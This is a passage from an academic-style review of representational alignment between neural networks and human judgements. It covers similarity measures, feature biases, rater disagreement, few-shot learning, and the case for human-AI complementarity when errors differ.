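For nonlinear networks, Theiss and colleagues show that choosing the smallest weights removes the auxiliary part if the essential neurons can produce the function on their own. Each remaining feature then counts towards the geometry in proportion to its contribution to the output. Under a further condition, which all six XOR solutions meet, each function has only one geometry. The two XOR families still have different geometries because they compute different functions that agree on the four XOR inputs. A researcher who sees only correct answers on those inputs therefore cannot tell which function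 a network computes.

This reply works better for ordinary networks than for models trained to match people. If a network learns a task under pressure to keep its weights small and its geometry turns out human-like, the match is some evidence that people and the network have solved similar problems. The meta-learned features of Demircan and colleagues, which were never trained on similarity judgements, are closer to this case. AligNet rewards the match directly, and its penalty keeps the weights near their starting values rather than pushing them towards zero, so neither theorem applies. Its student models did change in ways that affect behaviour, such as learning better from a single example. But the training aimed for a high score on odd-one-out choices, so that score isn't independent evidence of how the models reason.

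### What a readout could find and what the network uses

Geometry does constrain quite firmly what another system could easily extract from a representation. *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information* makes this precise by comparing the best linear readouts from two representations. Both readouts predict the same quantity, such as each item's size, and are fitted with a penalty on large weights. The agreement between their predictions, averaged over many randomly chosen quantities and suitably normalised, equals a popular similarity measure called linear CKA (centred kernel alignment).

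Other similarity measures correspond to other penalties on the readout. The copying networks with the first or second unit tripled have a linear CKA of only 0.45, although they compute the same function. Canonical correlation analysis, which corresponds to readouts that can rescale any direction without penalty, gives them a perfect 1. Both scores are informative, because the networks contain the same information but each makes a different part of it easy to read with small weights. This matters when a developer has few labelled examples, because the readout then has to rely on whatever is prominent in the representation. It is probably part of why AligNet's models do better in one-shot tests.

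The paper also proves that the distance between two suitably normalised representations, measured after rotating or flipping one to bring it as close as possible to the other, limits the average difference between their predictions. If the distance is small, the average difference must be small too. The reverse need not hold when the representations differ in many dimensions at once. But these results concern an average over all possible quantities, so two representations could lead to similar predictions for nearly all of them and still lead to different predictions for the one a dermatologist cares about, such as whether a mole is malignant.

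Almudévar and Ortega (2026), in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, derive functional similarity from representational similarity. They count two representations as similar if each can be reconstructed from the other through a permitted type of mapping, such as a linear one. If the reconstruction is perfect both ways, the two must be equally good for any task that depends only on the input. But equal performance on a task doesn't imply similar representations, because two networks can solve it equally well while discarding different irrelevant details.

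They tested this by "stitching" networks together. They joined the early layers of one network to the late layers of another through a small trainable layer, then compared the combined network's accuracy with that of the second network alone. Across 12,459 pairs of layers from 58 vision models, the chance that stitching preserved at least 95% of the accuracy approached certainty as reconstruction became perfect. Stitching also often succeeded when reconstruction was poor. Stitching frequently worked in only one direction, so they recommend testing both directions. The models did not include transformers, the type of network in Colin's legibility experiments.

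Almudévar and Ortega's result is compatible with Braun and colleagues' proof that the same representation can go with different functions, because "function" means different things in the two results. Almudévar and Ortega ask what a suitable output layer could do with a representation, whereas Braun and colleagues ask what the network's own output layer does. In the copying network whose output layer ignores the first unit, a new output layer could recover that unit perfectly, even though the network's answers don't depend on it.

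Information can be readable from a network's representations even when the network does not use it. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, report that a simple property of the input could be read with at least 98% accuracy from the last hidden layer of an untrained network. Such a network does essentially no reasoning, and the property was readable because it survived a few multiplications by random weights. Finding "animal" or "malignant" in a representation is therefore only a first step towards showing that the model relies on it.

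A more basic limit also applies to human-aligned models. Researchers can't connect a person's visual system to a network's output layer the way they can stitch two networks together.

### Simple features can drown out complex ones

Lampinen and colleagues showed in experiments that networks can have misleading geometries after normal training. They trained a network with 32 inputs, each 0 or 1, to produce two answers. The easy one was the value of a single input, and the hard one was whether the sum of four other inputs was odd. The network learned both perfectly, and its last layer used both in the same way, to give a yes or no answer.

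In the last hidden layer, however, the easy feature explained more than half of the variance and the hard one only about 5%. Most similarity measures depend on variance, so they mostly reflect the easy feature. A network trained on both tasks looked very similar to one trained only on the easy task and very different from one trained only on the hard task. In some comparisons, networks that had learned the same hard tasks looked less similar to each other than to networks that had learned only easy tasks.

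The researchers found two main causes. Networks learn easy features first, and what they learn first tends to stay prominent. When the researchers trained the network on the hard feature before the easy one, the gap narrowed but didn't close. A network can also compute a hard feature in several ways, as the XOR families illustrate, so the feature's effects spread over many directions that vary between networks. Common features also took up more variance than rare ones.

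Not all networks are biased towards simple features. When image networks had learned to name an object's colour, texture and shape, colour, the easiest of the three, accounted for the most variance in the representations of plain convolutional networks. In residual networks, which have extra connections that skip layers, shape accounted for the most, although it was the hardest. These shares of variance didn't show how much each feature mattered, because the networks had to name all three.

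This is more troubling than the elephant example for anyone judging whether an explanation is faithful. Suppose a model and a group of doctors both represent the size and colour of a mole prominently. Their geometries could match well even if the model's verdict depended on a subtle combination of properties that the doctors never consider. The doctors would probably find the similar cases it showed them sensible, but that combination might account for a few percent of the variance in the model's representations and hardly affect which cases appear.

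The two-dimensional maps that Muttenthaler and colleagues offered as evidence of interpretability have the same weakness. When Lampinen and colleagues reduced their own network's representation to its two strongest dimensions, the points separated clearly by the easy feature but hardly at all by the hard one. Using only those two dimensions, the network still performed the easy task perfectly but did no better than chance on the hard one.

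They expect sparse autoencoders to have a similar bias, because these learn to reproduce as much of the variance as possible. The autoencoders in Colin's clicking experiments failed to reproduce at least 10% of the variance, and a feature as faint as the hard one here could fall entirely within that part. The features that people find legible may therefore be the prominent ones, and a model may also depend on others that people have not been shown.

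*Representation biases*, a later review by Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025), points out that noise ceilings can hide the problem in studies of the brain. Researchers often set the ceiling by how well one person's brain activity predicts another's. If two people perform the same computation through incompatible patterns of activity, those patterns count as noise. A model could then reach the ceiling while missing something that every participant's brain does. The review's most extreme example is homomorphic encryption, a way to calculate on encrypted data without decrypting it. The encrypted numbers look nothing like the originals, but the calculation still gives the right answer.

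Low similarity scores can also mislead. Liu, Issa and colleagues (2026), in *Similarity of neural network representations in superposition*, consider two networks that represent the same features in superposition, with fewer neurons than features. If each network packs *n* features into *m* neurons at random, their expected similarity is roughly *m*/(*m* + *n*), or about 0.09 for 1,000 features and 100 neurons. In simulations, such a pair could score lower than two networks that had fewer features per neuron and shared only some of their features. Comparing features recovered by sparse autoencoders instead of raw activity raised the scores.

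### The same choices for different reasons

Even when a match includes the features that matter, it may depend on the choice of test items. If two properties always occur together in those items, a similarity analysis cannot show which one a system represents. Dujmović and colleagues studied this problem, which Braun and colleagues describe as confounding by correlations among the stimuli.

If the lizard and dog from the earlier example were photographed on grey backgrounds and the leaf and fern on green ones, a network that registers only background colour would group the lizard with the dog and the leaf with the fern. It would pick the same odd one out as people in all four triplets, so it would look better aligned than the earlier model, which matched people in two. A single photograph of a dog on a lawn would expose the problem, but a thousand more photographs with the same backgrounds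 would not. The network that reacted to a ruler next to a mole could pass in the same way if the rulers in the test set always lay beside the moles that dermatologists would group together.

In *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans*, Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2024) looked for such differences in real networks. They used the features of VGG-16, a version of the image classifier in Peterson's study, to compute 20 million odd-one-out choices among 24,102 photographs of the THINGS objects. They then fitted the same kind of statistical model to these choices and to the 4.7 million human ones. It explained the network's choices with 70 dimensions and the human choices with 68.

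Many of the network's dimensions looked human-like. Twelve people gave them labels such as food, technology, roundness and greenness. Heatmaps highlighted the expected parts of each picture, and images generated to score highly on a dimension showed the property in its label. The correlation between the two similarity matrices was 0.55.

Comparing the dimensions directly showed less similarity between the network and people. Two raters, who did not know which dimensions came from people, classified each one as visual, such as "round", semantic, such as "related to food", or a mixture of the two. Most of the human dimensions were semantic, while the network's were more often visual or mixed. The four other networks in the study also had a visual bias, though it was smaller in CLIP, which had learned from captions. Even dimensions that seemed to match differed in detail. For example, the network's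 "animal" dimension was very low for some pictures of animals and high for some pictures of cages and mesh.

That dimension seems legible but isn't. People can name it, and the usual visual explanations support the name, but anyone who relied on the name would be wrong about the cages. Marconato and colleagues ask for people and models to share a vocabulary of concepts, which requires more than a label that fits the most typical pictures.

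Mahner and colleagues also tested which dimensions mattered for each odd-one-out choice by removing one dimension at a time and recording how much the predicted probabilities changed. The most important dimension was usually semantic for people, but more often visual or mixed for the network. In a considerable share of cases, people and the network made the same choice because of different dimensions.

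In the removal test, the researchers removed dimensions from the statistical models they had fitted to the choices, not from VGG-16 or a human brain. The test therefore shows which dimensions best account for the choices, but it cannot prove that the network computes its answers from them. VGG-16 was also not trained on human judgements, so the visual bias may be weaker in a model that AligNet has retrained. Higher agreement with people's choices doesn't show whether it is, so someone would have to repeat the analysis on the retrained models.

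### Testing reasons by changing something

To find out whether a feature contributes to an answer, one has to change it and see whether the answer changes. Lampinen and colleagues did this for their two-task network. For each feature, they calculated the difference between the average representation when the feature is present and when it is absent. They then added or subtracted a multiple of this difference from each test item's representation.

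Moving the items along the easy feature's direction reversed the network's easy answer for every item and did not change its hard answers. Moving them along the hard feature's direction reversed every hard answer, and only extremely large changes also disturbed the easy answers. Reversing the hard answers took smaller changes. So the hard feature, with 5% of the variance, controlled its answer as completely as the easy feature, with more than 50%. The same test would identify the copying network whose output layer ignores the first unit, because changing that unit does not affect the output.

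A similar experiment on a human-aligned model could start with a direction that people can name, such as "irregular border" in pictures of moles. If the model diagnoses moles partly by their borders, moving a picture's representation along that direction should change the diagnosis. If the diagnosis stays the same, an explanation that cites the border is false, however closely the model's distances between pictures match dermatologists' judgments of similarity. A changed diagnosis would support the explanation, but a large artificial change can move the representation into a region that no real picture would reach, where the model's behaviour is weak evidence of how it treats ordinary pictures.

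One can also test an explanation by changing the network without changing its outputs. Suppose a classifier explains each verdict by showing the nearest past cases. A developer could rescale some of its neurons and compensate in the next layer, as Theiss and colleagues describe. Every verdict would stay the same, but different cases might now be nearest. If so, the choice of cases depended on something that did not affect the verdict. The cases might still help a doctor, but presenting them as the model's reasons would be closer to what Liu's butterfly study called persuasion than to justification.

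Neither test involves people, so neither can show that the model judges for the same reasons they do. To test that, researchers need to make the same change for both, which in practice means editing the input. They could remove the ruler from the photograph, smooth the border of the mole or put the dog on a lawn, and then ask people and the model to judge the edited picture. If both rely on the same properties, the same edits should change both sets of answers. Mahner and colleagues edited colours, shapes and backgrounds to check what drives VGG-16's dimensions. The dimensions mostly responded as their labels suggested, but the researchers did not compare these effects with changes in people's judgements.

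It also matters which judgement people make about the edited picture. Odd-one-out choices record how people group things, but people don't always decide by grouping. A dermatologist may find two moles very alike and still call one malignant because of a single detail. To learn whether a model diagnoses as doctors do, researchers would have to compare how edits change the model's diagnoses and the doctors'. A model could pass that test without human-like distances, as the networks with a tripled unit show, and even perfectly human distances wouldn't guarantee that it passes.

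## Whose judgements should a model match, and when does matching them cost something?

Researchers who want a model to represent moles as doctors do must first decide which doctors to match, and in what situation. One person groups the same items differently in different contexts, and people differ from one another, so there is no single human representation to match. Even where people agree, matching them can make a model worse at some tasks or lead it to repeat their mistakes.

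### The same items in a different context

A picture of a horse-drawn cart goes with a canoe when people are thinking about vehicles, and with a dog when they are thinking about animals. A model that represents each picture as a fixed point can produce only one of these pairings. *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment* proposes a way to make the similarities between pictures depend on context.

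The data came from Roads and Love, who had shown people grids of nine photographs and asked which two were most like the one in the centre. The researchers turned each answer into six triplets by combining the two chosen photographs with each of the six rejected ones. They treated the rejected photograph as the odd one out and the central photograph as the context. They used about a million trials for training and 126,000 for testing.

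The similarity of photographs *i* and *j* in context *c* is

*s*<sub>*ij*|*c*</sub> = *x*<sub>*i*</sub><sup>T</sup>*A*<sub>*c*</sub>*x*<sub>*j*</sub>

This resembles the full matrix that Attarian used for birds, except that a small network computes a new matrix *A*<sub>*c*</sub> from each context photograph. With a deer in the centre, the matrix gives more weight to what animals have in common. The cart then moves towards the dog, and the canoe becomes the odd one out, as it was for the participant. The table shows how often each version matched people's choices. The researchers adapted the version in the middle column to this task without letting it use the context.

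| Model | Unadapted (%) | Adapted, no context (%) | Adapted, with context (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 53.6 | 59.0 | 65.7 |
| DINOv2 with AligNet | 57.7 | 59.8 | 68.7 |
| SigLIP | 47.1 | 58.2 | 68.2 |
| SigLIP with AligNet | 57.1 | 59.5 | 68.5 |
| ViT | 38.6 | 46.0 | 53.9 |
| ViT with AligNet | 57.9 | 58.5 | 67.2 |

Adding context improved the AligNet models by about nine percentage points, which the paper reports as a relative gain of 15%. The original models gained about as much, so AligNet's training evidently hadn't already supplied the information that context provides.

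The result is weaker evidence of shifting representations than it looks, because participants chose the photographs most like the central one rather than choosing an odd one out. A model with fixed distances could imitate this by rejecting the photograph furthest from the central one, but the version without context never received the central photograph. Some of the nine points may therefore come just from knowing what people were comparing the photographs with. The paper doesn't report a fixed model that had this information. It acknowledges that only one person judged each grid, and that the conversion into triplets assumes the two chosen photographs are more like each other than like the rejected ones.

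### What an average person hides

People also attach different concepts to the same words. Oktar and colleagues describe a study in which Marti and colleagues collected similarity ratings and feature judgements for common animals and politicians. The analysis suggested that even simple concepts have 10 to 30 variants in the population, although people wrongly believe that others share their own.

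Oktar and colleagues suspect that these differences come more from experience than from differences between brains, partly because many neural networks trained on the same data end up with similar geometries. If they are right, radiologists should differ from their patients about X-rays, and people from different cultures should differ about foods or ceremonies that only some of them know. Liu's X-ray judgements came from laypeople, who may then have been the wrong people to match in a tool meant for radiologists.

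Pooling everyone's answers hides such differences. Suppose half the people group a whale with a shark because both live in the sea, and the other half group it with a dog because both are mammals. The pooled data give each answer a probability of 50%. A model trained on these probabilities, as AligNet's teacher is, would treat the whale as uncertain, even though each person is sure of their answer.

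The average also leaves out how one person's answers are related. Someone who groups the whale with the dog will probably group a dolphin with the dog too. A model of the average person would still give each answer about the dolphin a 50% chance, whereas a model that used the person's first answer could predict the second. Hebart's data suggest that individuals have consistent tendencies a model could learn, since people agreed with their own earlier answers much more often than with other people's.

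Some datasets remove disagreement altogether. NIGHTS, the dataset used for the more legible version of DINOv2, keeps only triplets on which six to ten raters were unanimous (Sundaram, Fu and colleagues, 2024, *When Does Perceptual Alignment Benefit Vision Representations?*). If 30% of people see a triplet differently from the rest, eight raters will all agree only about 6% of the time, so the dataset will usually exclude it. If 10% do, the dataset keeps the triplet about 43% of the time, but with no record of the minority's view.

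Unanimity reduces noise but does not remove a bias that the raters share. If most raters judged a photograph of a woman in a white coat to be more like a nurse than like a doctor, training would move her picture closer to pictures of nurses, and a search for pictures of doctors might rank it lower. With a method like AligNet's, the teacher could repeat this bias in millions of triplets that no person has checked. Sundaram and colleagues did not test for such biases, but they warn of them, especially when the raters come from a narrow range of backgrounds. They cite language models whose outputs moved closer to the opinions of high-income liberals after training on human feedback.

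### Is it better to be very human-like or not at all?

A model can become better at its task without becoming more human-like. *Human alignment of neural network representations* found that larger ImageNet models were more accurate but not consistently better aligned. In *Alignment with human representations supports robust few-shot learning*, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023) offer an explanation for such mixed results. They argue that performance should have a U-shaped relationship with alignment, so that models with high or low alignment learn well from a few examples and those in between learn badly.

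Their argument treats learning as communication over a noisy line. A teacher sees a new object, and a student has to work out where it belongs among familiar ones. The student can ask questions such as "Is it closer to the dog or to the leaf?", and each answer provides at most one bit of information. If teacher and student disagree on a share *ε* of such comparisons, each answer has a probability *ε* of being wrong from the student's point of view. The information per answer is then

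*C* = 1 + *ε* log<sub>2</sub> *ε* + (1 − *ε*) log<sub>2</sub>(1 − *ε*)

and the number of answers needed is proportional to 1/*C*. With 10% disagreement, an answer carries 0.53 bits, so the student needs about 1.9 times as many answers as with none. With 30% it needs 8.4 times as many, and with 50% the answers are useless. With 90%, however, an answer carries 0.53 bits again, because a student who knows that the teacher is nearly always wrong can reverse every answer.

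To test the prediction, Sucholutsky and Griffiths measured the alignment of 491 image models. They used more than 425,000 similarity judgements from about 1,200 people on Peterson's six sets of photographs. They then trained simple classifiers on each model's representations, using 1 to 80 examples per category. The five most aligned models learned far better than the others, and the five least aligned usually beat the five closest to the average. The same pattern appeared on difficult or unusual pictures, as the table shows for one of the three alignment measures.

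| Average accuracy on | Five most aligned (%) | Five nearest the average (%) | Five least aligned (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs that fool most models (ImageNet-A) | 59.9 | 10.3 | 30.9 |
| Paintings, toys and other renditions (ImageNet-R) | 61.6 | 39.2 | 51.3 |
| Sketches (ImageNet-Sketch) | 48.1 | 26.9 | 38.1 |

These averages do not control for the models' accuracy on ImageNet, but the researchers also found significant correlations after controlling for it. They estimate that alignment predicts about 20% of the variation in how well models learn from one example. The effect was smaller for pictures of clothing and smaller still for handwritten digits, which look least like the photographs used to measure alignment.

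The theory and the test centre the U at different points. In the theory, the bottom of the U is at 50% disagreement, the level expected from a model unrelated to people. A model on the left side of the U must systematically reverse human judgements, putting the lizard closer to the leaf whenever people put it closer to the dog. In the test, the middle of the U is the average model. Even the unadjusted classifier in Peterson's study predicted people's ratings to some extent, so the average model probably agrees with people well above chance. If so, the theory predicts that models that agree with people less than average will do worse, not better.

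Sucholutsky and Griffiths report that one family of models, BEiT, had very low alignment but learned well from few examples. The reasons these models learn well may have little to do with how they differ from people.

The researchers also suggest that a developer who cannot achieve high alignment might do better to avoid it altogether. This advice is risky because they compared different models without changing any model's alignment. When Muttenthaler and colleagues used AligNet to change models' alignment, one-shot accuracy usually rose, even for models that started with low scores. The researchers are more convincing when they caution that in fields such as protein folding, where people have no useful sense of what is similar, a model should match the physics instead.

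### Which tasks gain and which lose

Sundaram and colleagues trained several image models further on 13,900 NIGHTS triplets and compared them with the originals. They used six models, including DINO, DINOv2, CLIP and a combination of three models, in the counting, garment and classification tests. They tested only DINO and DINOv2 on segmentation and depth.

| Task | Scores that changed | Example |
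|---|---|---|
| Counting objects | 35 of 36 improved | DINOv2's average error on one dataset fell from 1.18 to 0.84 objects |
| Finding a garment in a shop's photographs | All 18 improved | CLIP's first result was right 8.6% of the time, up from 4.6% |
| Dividing a picture into labelled regions | 16 of 20 improved | DINO's pixel accuracy on one dataset rose from 54.8% to 60.2% |
| Estimating depth | 27 of 36 improved | DINO improved more consistently than DINOv2 |
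| Classifying natural images | 35 of 42 got worse | The largest drop was 6.7 points, from 90.4% to 83.7% |

Results on satellite and medical images were mixed, and most of the changes were small. The aligned models were also better at choosing examples for another model to learn from. The researchers gave OpenFlamingo, a model that handles images and text, the three labelled pictures nearest to the one it had to classify. OpenFlamingo was more accurate when the aligned models chose these pictures, including on eye scans for diabetic retinopathy. This is similar to case-based decision support, except that the examples go to a model instead of a doctor.

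NIGHTS probably explains much of this pattern. The pictures in a triplet have roughly the same content but differ in pose, layout, colour or the number of objects. People notice these differences, which matter for counting or for finding a particular dress. The differences matter less for naming what is in a picture, and they can mislead a classifier when two species look alike. The aligned DINOv2 that Colin and colleagues found more legible fits this pattern, since it had lost seven points of accuracy on ImageNet.

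When Sundaram and colleagues instead used the same number of triplets from THINGS, counting and garment search became worse. Triplets derived from ImageNet's categories, with no human judgements of similarity, made little difference, so extra training alone doesn't explain the gains, although the different pictures might. More training didn't always help either. Garment search improved quickly at first and then declined after about 1,000 steps, although it stayed above its original level.

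Later work suggests that the harm to classification is avoidable. AligNet starts from THINGS, the dataset that harmed classification here, yet it usually improved one-shot classification. Muttenthaler and colleagues also found that AligNet hardly changed how well models match people's judgements of small visual distortions. An earlier method, gLocal, aligned the broad structure of a model's space while preserving its local structure. According to *Human-Aligned Image Models Improve Visual Decoding from the Brain* (2025), gLocal maintained or slightly improved performance on other tasks.

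The timing of the training may matter too. Hu, Wang and Zhao (2025), in *Beginning With You*, used the NIGHTS judgements to set a CLIP image encoder's starting weights, then trained it on pictures and captions in the usual way. They report better results across 29 classification tests, without training the model specifically for them. These studies show that training on human judgements need not make a model a worse classifier, but they can't show which method is best because they used different models and tests.

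### A partner that makes the same mistakes

If a person makes the final decision, a developer may have reason to avoid a human-like model even when it is as accurate as the alternatives. Such a model may repeat the person's errors, which a model that represents cases differently might catch. A human–AI team achieves complementarity when it does better than either the person or the system alone. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) adds that the two must use their abilities in a way that corrects each other's errors.

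Suppose a doctor and a model each get 80 out of 100 yes-or-no cases right.

| Their errors | Both right | They disagree | Both wrong | Best possible team | Team that tosses a coin when they disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Are identical | 80 | 0 | 20 | 80 | 80 |
| Are independent | 64 | 32 | 4 | 96 | 80 |
| Never overlap | 60 | 40 | 0 | 100 | 80 |

A doctor and a model that make different errors could achieve more as a team, but the team gains nothing unless the doctor can tell when the model is right. *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* (2026) derives a limit on how correlated the members' errors can be for teams that choose between two answers by confidence. If both members are 80% accurate, the team can do better than either only if the correlation is below 0.8. This limit falls as the members become more accurate.

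Grgić-Hlača, Castelluccia and Gummadi (2022), in *Taking Advice from (Dis)Similar Machines*, tested how people respond to machine advisers whose errors are similar to or different from human errors. To learn which cases were hard for people, they first asked 305 participants to judge whether defendants would reoffend, whether speed daters wanted to meet again, or whether people in photographs were over 21. They then created artificial advisers that were equally accurate but erred on the hardest cases, on the easiest ones, or at random. Another 596 people answered each question, saw an adviser's answer and could then change their own.

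| | Errors on hard cases | Random errors | Errors on easy cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| First answers that conflicted with the advice | 26% | 44% | 57% |
| Conflicting advice that people accepted | 43% | 31% | 26% |
| All answers that people changed to match the advice | 11% | 14% | 15% |

People were more willing to accept conflicting advice from the adviser whose errors resembled their own, but that adviser had fewer chances to correct them. Compared with the adviser that failed on easy cases, they also rated it as more useful, more accurate and easier to understand, in the sense of predicting its answers. Yet in an exploratory analysis, people's accuracy rose slightly more with the less human-like advisers.

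People were also better at recognising bad advice when it concerned easy cases. According to the researchers' statistical model, they accepted about 36% of the correct conflicting advice from the less human-like adviser, which failed on easy cases, but only 12% of its incorrect conflicting advice. For the human-like adviser, the figures were 47% and 34%. This makes sense, because someone who is sure that a face belongs to a child will not believe an adviser that puts the person over 21. Still, people rejected nearly two-thirds of the less human-like adviser's correct conflicting advice, so they missed most of its potential benefit.

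*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020) reports a similar pattern with real AI systems. In one of its tasks, the system's errors correlated much more strongly with people's than in the others, and its help brought smaller gains. The tasks also differed in other ways, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment with artificial advisers.

### When nobody knows how good the machine is

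People often have to use a model without knowing how accurate it is on their particular problem. Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, show mathematically why shared errors matter more in this situation. Someone who knew exactly how a model's forecasts relate to the truth could benefit from any new information in them. Someone who knows only that the forecasts have at least some relation to the truth can be certain of benefiting only if

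*γ* < *δ* × (share of the variation in the person's own forecasts that is noise)

Here *δ* is the lowest covariance between the model's forecast and the truth that the person considers possible, and *γ* is the highest covariance between the model's errors and the person's. Suppose *δ* is 0.5. If half of the variation in the person's forecasts is noise, *γ* must be below 0.25, but if only a fifth is noise, it must be below 0.1. An expert can therefore tolerate less overlap in errors than a novice can. If the errors are uncorrelated or negatively correlated, the condition always holds.

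Byun and Wilder compared people's forecasts with those of GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini, two OpenAI models from 2025. The correlation between human and model errors was 0.963 for questions about future events and 0.216 for the results of 43 social science experiments. The first figure probably exaggerates how similarly people and the models arrive at their forecasts. If two forecasters both give an event a 50% chance for unrelated reasons, their errors will be identical whatever happens.

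The researchers also prompted the model to think differently from people. Asking for contrarian reasoning lowered the correlations to 0.498 and −0.338, the only one of 12 cases in which a correlation became negative. In that case, combining the human and model forecasts reduced the squared error by about 6% compared with the best use of the human forecasts alone. Byun and Wilder conclude that developers may have to train models specifically to complement people rather than to match them.

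These studies concern similar errors, which can occur without similar representations, and vice versa. If doctors confuse two rashes because they look alike, a model trained on the doctors' similarity judgements will probably place the two close together. Showing doctors similar cases from that model could then reinforce their confusion. But the model's output layer might still distinguish the rashes using a less prominent feature, in which case its diagnosis would reveal the error even though its examples would not.

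### Can people learn to see what the machine sees?

One reply to the complementarity objection is that a machine's different view of a problem helps people only if they can understand it. Oktar and colleagues suggest that people who see an algorithm make a strange mistake may infer that it represents the problem differently than they do, and then discount its advice. One solution is to make the machine more human-like, and another is to teach people what it has learned.

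Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, studied AlphaZero, which learned chess by playing against itself. They searched its internal representations for directions that distinguished the moves it chose from worse alternatives. They kept those that contained information missing from human games and that another AI system could learn from examples. In a separate check with familiar chess concepts, pushing AlphaZero's representation along a concept's direction improved its play on puzzles that required the concept. This suggests that such directions can affect its moves and are not merely readable from its activity.

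Four grandmasters then each solved puzzles based on three or four of the new concepts. They studied the moves AlphaZero chose for those puzzles and the continuations it had calculated, then tried new puzzles on the same concepts.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 16 |

Together the players went from 13 correct answers to 24 out of 52. This is encouraging, but no comparison group practised without AlphaZero's solutions, and the later puzzles may have been easier. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move, so the players may partly have learned to guess its style.

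The players' comments show more clearly what they learned. One concept involved improving your own pieces while restricting the opponent's. In a puzzle on this concept, AlphaZero moved a bishop forward to provoke a pawn move that left a weakness, then retreated the bishop. The weakness later justified giving up the queen. The grandmaster had moved the bishop straight to its final square, but called AlphaZero's idea "clever" after seeing the continuation. That player solved none of the four puzzles on this concept before the lesson and two of four afterwards.

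Another concept, accepting a loss of material in return for more space, was not taught successfully. A grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in one of the first puzzles but rejected the right pawn advance in a later one because the opponent could keep the extra material. Schut and colleagues think that people and AlphaZero prioritise the same considerations differently, and that this concept may need more examples. They also noticed that players sometimes mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments and then chose another.

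Chess is unusually well suited to this kind of teaching because AlphaZero can show the moves that follow from an idea, and a grandmaster can check whether they work. A program that classifies moles can display similar cases or name a feature, but it has no sequence of moves to show. A dermatologist who does not already see what the cases have in common may therefore be unable to check whether the program has found a real pattern.
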